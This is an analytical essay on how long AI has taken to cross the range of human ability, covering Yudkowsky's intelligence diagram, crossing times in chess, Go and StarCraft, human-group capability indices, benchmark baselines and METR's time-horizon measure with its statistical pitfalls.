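In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and a long line to the right for minds beyond any human. He put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. He argued that they differ only by small adjustments to one design, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

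The physical limits on computation suggest that intelligence far above Einstein's may be possible, whether or not people differ widely. But the time AI needs to get from the level of the least able person to that of the most able depends on how far apart those two people are. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument that they are close together is weak, because chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees can.

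In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) describes the argument that if the human range is narrow, AI would be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human, so it would not spend years "employable but cognitively limited". She calls the argument "superficially plausible".

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* makes the opposing case that human abilities vary widely. On most tasks, some people perform at or near the worst possible level, and the best are often many times better than the mediocre. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Runners have nearly the same anatomy, but the fastest run a mile about four times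 as fast as mediocre ones.

These ratios depend heavily on the measure. On a hard enough exam, a modest difference in ability can separate no marks from full marks. The fourfold advantage over a mile is only twofold over 100 metres. AI Impacts also concedes that large gaps may come from training rather than underlying ability.

It also gives reasons to doubt that differences among people reveal much about AI. Each generation adds harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually, so people would vary in ability even if a human-level mind were extremely hard to design. Most machines get worse when a random part breaks, and adding a random part rarely improves them. A brain-dead person's brain may have nearly the same structure as a healthy one, but an engineer who had built the equivalent of a dead brain would still not be close to building a working one. Records of how long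 AI has taken to cross the human range are more direct evidence.

### Scott Alexander's attempt to reconcile them

The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw Grace's data, in which chess and Go programs took decades to cross the human range. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried several ways to reconcile the diagram with the data. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why AI should take so long to cross a distance that looks tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

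Perhaps people play chess with very little of their brain's power. Alexander imagines a girl whose expensive gaming computer will run only Minecraft, so she builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, and it is slow however fast the computer is. If a weak player's brain handles chess this indirectly while a master's applies its full power to recognising patterns, two similar brains could differ greatly in chess skill. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

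A task may also combine many skills, with AI far above people in some and far below them in others. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and AI takes one year to cross the human range on each. If it enters the range on a new skill every two years, it takes 19 years to cross the range on all ten. AI can therefore be slow to cross the human range on a task even when the range for each skill is narrow.

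Alexander thought this was true but found it odd that such mixtures so often average out within the human range. A reader of Slate Star Codex replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets.

Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is vast. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years and the village idiot after 12.5, then need another 37.5 years to match Einstein.

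Alexander worried that evolution's quick move from apes to Einstein might mean intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as one can enlarge a hydrogen bomb by adding hydrogen. AI might then cross even a very wide range fast. He saw no sign of this in the AI of 2017, when improving a chess program still took a lot of work.

### Crossing times before language models

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on particular tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, adds a figure for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

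| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) | Best player in the world (2017) | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
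| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |

Chess has the best scale for measuring the human range. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many points in their games. A beginner's rating is about 800 and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so the formula gives Carlsen odds of about 160,000 to one against a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from a 1957 program to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The 1957 program's rating of around 800 comes from a chart that gives no source. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

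Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human. Their top rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. These figures are rough because the early rating is so uncertain. But a natural threshold at the top of human ability should have noticeably changed the rate of improvement, and there is no visible sign of that.

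The other dates are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about 1980s programs, which did not play in rated tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) puts the time to reach "high professional" level in the real-time strategy game at about 21 years. Korzekwa (2020) reports that the starting date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

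The end of the StarCraft range is also uncertain. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but many observers complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. A later version could beat 99.8 per cent of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), but about one player in 500 was still better.

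ImageNet is the exception among these tasks, and its human range is based on six people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people with no special practice each made up to five guesses at the category of each photograph. Their median error rate was 19 per cent. The top of the range is one person who had practised on several hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest beat the untrained group with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and in 2015 a program beat the practised person with 4.5 per cent. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so a talented person with years of practice might do much better, and the crossing would then have taken longer.

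### How the starting point and the effort change the result

At their average pace of improvement, chess programs would have taken 49 years to reach the champion's level from a beginner's 800 points, 33 years from an average player's 1500 and 16 years from a typical professional's 2200. The gap between the average player and the champion is thus about two thirds of the whole range. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that, in mental tasks generally, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than the diagram with Einstein suggests.

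Accounts of sudden progress usually start near the top of the human range. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player without a handicap, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Counted from September 2015, the crossing took six months. IBM's Watson went from the level of a weaker *Jeopardy!* champion to beating the best in only two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

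Estimates of the crossing time also depend on what counts as the top of the human range. AI Impacts treats the annotator with 5.1 per cent errors as a trained human near the top. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same error rate as average, calls twice that rate "beginner" and half of it "superhuman", and gets two years from beginner to average and another two from average to superhuman. For poker, it ends the crossing at a program that nobody can beat, 18 years after above-average play. Polaris, an earlier program developed by the University of Alberta in 2007, had already beaten a team of professionals. If the crossing ends there instead, it took about ten years.

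A crossing time also depends on how much work people put into the problem. If a crossing takes 1,000 researcher-years, a field with 20 researchers needs 50 years and a field with 500 needs two. The rapid crossing on ImageNet came while research groups were competing in an annual contest that began in 2010. Without figures for the effort in each field, we cannot conclude from crossing times of 49 years for chess and three years for labelling photographs that the human range is sixteen times as wide in chess.

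### Human groups on a capability index

Board games are a small part of what people do, so a comparison across many tests is more useful. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts groups of people on a scale closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers took human scores from published papers and entered each group into the database as if it were an AI model. They then extended a straight line through the best three models at each date to find when AI reached each group's level.

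| Group | Who they are | Position on the scale | Date AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | Specialists, typically with a PhD in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | The very best, such as champions | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

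The forecast for when AI reaches the level of top performers has a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. On this scale, experts are as far from top performers as average people are from experts, and AI covers both distances at about 0.8 units a year. AI takes four years and ten months to go from the level of average people to that of top performers, with no sign of a jump when it reaches any of the groups.

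The human data are very sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. The position of top performers depends on the best player of a geography game and a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90 per cent on one test. One doctoral student in computer science scored 40 per cent on the medallist's mathematics test, and that score helps to place skilled generalists.

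The interval around October 2027 doesn't account for uncertainty about where top performers fall on the scale. If they were one unit lower, AI would have reached them in the summer of 2026 at the same rate of progress, well outside the stated interval. The choice of tests matters just as much. The researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above the experts, who had mostly taken harder tests.

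The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also warns that AI that matches experts on closed questions cannot necessarily replace them at work. The dates describe progress on technical and scientific tests, which leave out most of the ambiguity and long-running effort in a real job.

### Separate abilities, separate crossings

Measuring intelligence on a single scale assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. This is roughly true of people, in that someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can usually answer a common-sense question about where objects are in a room. AI models often solve the chemistry problem but get the common-sense question wrong. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, objects to ranking minds on a single scale at all, and notes that without such a ranking there is no single quantity called intelligence that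 could grow exponentially.

An extension of the work on human groups, completed at the end of August 2026, therefore replaces the single scale with four abilities. It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index, but with a separate weight *a* for each ability and a floor *c* for the score that guessing would earn. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

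where the θs are the test-taker's four abilities and *b* is the test's difficulty. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On an exam with four options, a test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty should score 62.5 per cent, halfway between guessing and perfection.

The date at which AI passes each human level depends on the ability. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models have probably passed every human group, and every model since 2023 scores above them. This partly reflects breadth of memory, since even chemists with a PhD scored only 43 per cent on one chemistry test that favours wide recall. On *agentic* work, meaning long tasks with many actions, AI was just reaching the level of skilled generalists in August 2026, and the trend would take it past committees of experts by the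 middle of 2027. On abstract puzzles, it had probably passed average people, but the trend puts it level with experts only in spring 2027 and with top performers in mid-2028. The last ability is measured by older question-answering tests, and there is no basis for a forecast because nobody has given them to the newest models.

On the single scale, AI reached the level of domain experts in May 2025. When abilities are measured separately, it passed experts in science by 2023 but had still not passed them on puzzles more than three years later. Alexander's idea of uneven skills would predict this gap. The date when AI reached expert level therefore depends on the mix of tests used.

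The four-ability results are even less certain than those from the single scale. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score, so the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic work but remains below average people on puzzles. The human categories are also loose, since the trained mathematician who represented top performers on the single scale was counted as a domain expert in the four-ability analysis.

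Another approach is to rate what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a system in which a language model rates how much a question requires of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from level 0 to level 5 and above. A student who fails a physics question may not know the physics or may have misread a long text, and separate ratings help to distinguish the two.

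Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to tie these levels to the whole world's population. If a share *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, the question's level is −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. Level 5 means that one person in 100,000 would succeed if the base is 10, but one in 243 if the base is 3. How an AI at level 5 compares with people therefore depends on the base.

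Romero and colleagues estimate the base by using a language model to extrapolate from real results, many of them from international school tests, to the rest of humanity, given differences in age, schooling and health. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. The check is sensible, but it can't confirm that the method works when extended from schoolchildren to all adults, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world. Their results suggest that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, which agrees with the four-ability analysis.

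School test results can also serve as a reference without extrapolation. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, language models overtook 13- and 14-year-olds who scored in roughly the top fifth on an international test, in every ADeLe ability that could be compared. Progress across 21 models was nearly linear for nearly all abilities. The questions were text only and none went above level 5, so positions above that level are extrapolations.

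But a scale based on rarity can't measure how wide the human range is for an engineer. With a base of 10, the best person among eight billion is at level 9.9 on any ability, whether they are far ahead of everyone else or only slightly ahead.

### Why recent crossings are shorter

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that where AI has passed experts since 2023, it has typically taken one or two years to do so from well below their level. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best model scored 39 per cent in late 2023, while experts in each field scored 65 per cent. Models passed the experts about a year later. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025. These crossings were much faster than the 49 years AI took in chess, and they seem to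 support Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow.

Part of the contrast comes from measurement, because the recent crossings start much higher in the human range. Highly educated people from other fields scored only 22 per cent on a selection of GPQA questions, slightly worse than guessing, so a model at 39 per cent was probably ahead of them. An Olympiad silver medal is also far above the ordinary human level in mathematics. And a test written in 2023 can't show a twenty-year crossing by 2026, so the slow cases are missing. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. AI Impacts had placed robots in the fumbling part of the human range in this field years before.

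Different starting points explain only part of why AI crossed the human range faster on the new tests than in chess. At their average pace, chess programs would still have needed 16 years to go from a professional's rating to the champion's. The range may be narrower on the new tests, or AI may now improve faster. Growth in computing power gives a rough way to tell which.

For most of the history of computer chess, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of about 80,000 in the 33 years that programs would have needed to go from an average player to the best. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which amounts to a factor of about 70,000 over the four years and ten months from average people to top performers on the capability scale.

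The close match is partly luck. The chess figure ignores better algorithms and larger budgets, and the other figure relies on a forecast and very few human scores. But by this calculation, AI could cross a range as wide as the one in chess in about five years at the present rate of growth. Faster progress is therefore enough to explain most of the shorter times, even if the range is no narrower than in chess.

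Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that the change took less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That share depends on when the count starts. Chess programs, for example, entered the human range almost as soon as they could play, then spent decades in it. Counting in years also makes the recent period look short, because developers now add computing power much faster than they did for most of those 75 years.

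A better reply from people who still favour a narrow range is that language models make up for mediocre reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge. On this view, the past few years show how fast AI accumulates human knowledge, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person might yet cross the range very quickly. The high scores for knowledge and lower ones for puzzles fit this account. But models have also been improving steadily on the puzzles, where memory helps least. On that trend, they would still take until nearly two years after August 2026, when they were at about the level of skilled generalists, to match the best people.

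## How human baselines make progress look sudden

When AI reaches "human level" on a test depends on the human score that the test's makers recorded. A *human baseline* is the score of a particular group of people, and charts usually show it as a flat line that AI scores rise toward. The group can range from a handful of people to hundreds, and the time they spent on the test can range from minutes to hours.

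### How researchers make a baseline

METR's baseline for software tasks is unusually large and well documented. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. The researchers collected over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, including attempts at the very short tasks, which METR's own staff did.

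The pay affected the results, because a contractor who got stuck could expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. On tasks of a minute or longer, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues think many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, lost interest or had to stop. They therefore used only the successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to drop out.

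Developers who compare their models with people don't always give this much detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks them to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025, a small sample, against the standard and found noticeable gaps. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators who rely on benchmarks should require developers to disclose the credentials and pay of the people who write the hardest questions.

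### One AI score, several human levels

Margondai and colleagues note that experts score 65 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but 74 per cent if we discount mistakes they identified themselves. A model that scores 70 per cent therefore outperforms the experts only if those mistakes count.

The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Nearly every puzzle had at least one human solver, so one could put human level at about 100 per cent. But only 62 per cent of the 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. An AI that solved 80 per cent of the puzzles would easily exceed that success rate, yet it would fail on many puzzles that somebody had solved in a few minutes.

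Human baselines also depend on working conditions. A Microsoft-affiliated team gave an AI system 304 difficult published medical cases, and it diagnosed at least 80 per cent correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. Their score is weak evidence of how a hospital with specialists and a library would have done.

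The time limit can even reverse the ranking of humans and AI. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which people and AI systems try to get the best score they can. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. A chart based on these results would show AI well above the human level or far below it, depending on which time limit it used.

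Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix real faults in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. Whether AI is "as good as a programmer" at such work therefore depends heavily on whether it is compared with the maintainers or the contractors.

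### Why scores start near zero and stop near the top

The choice of questions can make progress look sudden even if the human baseline is sound. Benchmark makers want tests that are hard for current AI, so they often discard questions it can already answer. Kwa and colleagues give two examples, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time.

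Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions. The best AI answers 600 correctly and a typical expert answers 700. The team throws away the 600 that the AI got right and publishes the other 400. If experts find these no harder than the rest, they still score 70 per cent while the AI scores zero, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 70.

Now suppose that AI halves its failures every year and still answers the questions it could answer before. Over three years, its score would rise from 60 per cent to 80, 90 and 95 on the original 1,000 questions, and from 0 to 50, 75 and 88 on the published test. It would pass the experts on the full set in the first year, but on the published test it would go from zero to above expert level in two years.

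The choice of tests also hides progress near the top of the scale. Halving the number of errors raises a score of 50 per cent to 75, but a score of 98 per cent only to 99. Mistakes in the answer key further limit the scores that a test can usefully measure. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5 per cent of MMLU questions have such mistakes, so an AI that gave only correct answers might score less than 94 per cent. When the leading models' scores bunch together near the top, researchers move to a harder test on which scores start low again. The published results therefore show many steep rises, few of which span the whole human range.

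Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, rose especially fast. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI scored 0.50 per cent at the March launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test.

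If one treats the score as a chance of success and sets *a* to 1 in the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, the three models lie 5.3 units below the test's difficulty, 0.8 below it and 0.5 above it. That is a gain of 4.5 units in about four months and then 1.4 in six weeks, or roughly one unit a month throughout. The first gain is uncertain, because a launch score of 1 per cent instead of 0.5 would have made it 0.7 units smaller. Still, the scores are compatible with fast, fairly even progress, without a sudden leap in the summer.

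The choice of harness mattered almost as much as the months of progress. According to the foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Depending on the harness, then, the same model is either well short of the human level or practically at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and calls the test saturated.

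FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems at launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

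These two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, the first score would have been only about 9 per cent on the rest. AI became much better at these problems within 14 months. Neither score shows how much better AI now is than the test's authors, since a perfect score sets only a lower limit on its ability.

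### METR's time horizon

A measure with no maximum score would avoid both ends of this problem. METR's *time horizon* uses human working time for this purpose. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Some take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take up to 30 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so times of 30 minutes and 2 hours give a length of 1 hour. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times. The researchers then fit a curve for its chance of success on a task of length *t*:

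1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. An AI with a horizon of one hour would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes.

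Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average (95 per cent interval 166 to 240 days). *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evidence on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

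Time horizons depend on human baselines as much as test scores do. If METR had timed its own maintainers instead of contractors, and the maintainers had been 5 to 18 times faster on every task, all horizons would be shorter by the same factor. A two-hour horizon would become 7 to 24 minutes. At the latest rate of growth, AI would make up the difference in 8 to 15 months, and the doubling time would not change.

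Errors that affect short and long tasks differently are more troublesome, because they change the apparent speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Its task times were annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need, rather than measured times. METR's contractors tried four of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

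Such underestimates make weak models look weaker than they are, because these models succeed mostly on easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same year. Underestimating how long easy tasks take people may therefore have made progress look twice as fast.

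METR's own timings seem more robust in this respect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. It remains untested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and recent progress look slower than it was.

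A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect a small or a large gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore take an AI from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. METR's curve misses this flat stretch because it assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian nevertheless found that METR's published horizons follow their own estimate of AI ability almost exactly, which they call a coincidence, and they don't dispute the exponential trend.

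In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to look for the effect of training compute alone. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, levelling off slightly at the top. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so the evidence is modest, but it shows no model size at which the horizon jumps.

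### What the task suite leaves out

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so the suite could no longer measure their abilities precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was double that of the previous leading model, released two months earlier, but nobody could tell whether progress had sped up. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and older ones by less.

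Adding longer tasks helps only if someone knows how long they take people. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it had no usable human times for 29 per cent of these tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score all of them, none involves other people, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. These averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points on both the tidier and the messier half of tasks shorter than an hour. Messiness therefore lowered AI's success rate without visibly slowing its progress, at least within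 this narrow range.

METR's critics think these limits are more serious. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the artificial tasks and to what he considers a small and biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that success half the time is a low standard and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. Naam suspects a selection effect, since researchers favour tasks that a machine can mark. METR's comparison across fields is also selective, because it leaves out benchmarks on which the time humans take barely predicts AI success and a time horizon would therefore mean little.

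METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI systems can therefore have a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks and still perform poorly on work a researcher might finish in an afternoon.

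### A constant rate of failure

It may seem odd that an AI can do an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. If λ is this failure rate, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

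e^(−λt)

The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. It equals ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 0.69 ÷ λ, where λ is the failure rate. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

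On this model, the horizon can grow exponentially without any new kind of ability, as long as the failure rate halves at regular intervals. This steady progress looks abrupt on a test whose tasks are all the same length, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task.

The model also gives horizons for stricter standards. For an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of one working week, they are:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
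|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

The lower rows are guesses, since Kwa and colleagues say their data cannot show what happens at such high success rates. METR's own curve, with β at 0.6, gives 12 minutes for 99 per cent success instead of 35, and Ord found that the two curves fit METR's results about equally well.

Nguyen and Fithian report that when the same AI attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. If only chance and the length of the task mattered, the figure would be about 60 per cent. These results don't fit well with a single hourly failure rate for all tasks. Much of the failure that looks random must come from differences between tasks, some of which an AI can nearly always do and some of which it can almost never do.

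People don't fit the model well either. METR's contractors succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1 per cent of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed over 20 per cent. They may have been better than AI at noticing and fixing their mistakes. The result could also come from pooling strong and weak workers, since the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

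### Why a human-time scale can run to infinity

If people's success falls more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer, AI may be ahead on short tasks and behind on long ones. This suggests a different definition of the horizon, in which the required chance of success is not 50 per cent but whatever people achieve at that length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure of this kind. It leads to a striking argument:

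1. The horizon is the length of task at which AI stops being as reliable as people.
2. An AI that is more reliable than people at every length never reaches such a point, so its horizon is infinite.
3. A finite improvement can take an AI from being worse than people on long tasks to being better at every length.
4. Therefore the horizon must shoot up to infinity at a finite level of ability.

Suppose people fail 10 per cent of tasks whatever their length, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and then fail at a rate of 1 per cent an hour. Their chance of success on a task of t hours is 0.9 × e^(−0.01t). Suppose the AI never misreads instructions but fails at a higher hourly rate λ. The two chances are equal at a horizon of ln(1/0.9) ÷ (λ − 0.01), or about 0.105 ÷ (λ − 0.01) hours.

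| AI's failure rate per hour | 50% horizon | Horizon at human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4% | 17 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2% | 35 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours | Infinite |

The AI makes the same proportional improvement at every step, and its 50 per cent horizon doubles each time. Measured against people, its horizon more than doubles, then triples, then becomes infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that the human-relative horizon of LLMs has risen more steeply than METR's and fits a faster-than-exponential curve better. The table suggests this could happen even if AI's failure rate were falling at a steady pace.

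The argument is valid for this scale, but the infinity comes from dividing by a difference that shrinks to zero. Nothing special happens to the AI at that moment; it makes half as many mistakes as before, and the next halving will be about as useful. An infinite horizon means only that the length of a task no longer puts the AI at a disadvantage. Kwa and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply unlimited power.

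The date when the AI's horizon becomes infinite depends on the people in the baseline. If a more careful group failed at 0.5 per cent an hour, the AI in the bottom row would have a horizon of 21 hours, and its failure rate would have to halve again for the horizon to become infinite. Using contractors who give up early because of the way they are paid would make that date earlier. METR's contractors had a 50 per cent horizon of only about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low for this reason.

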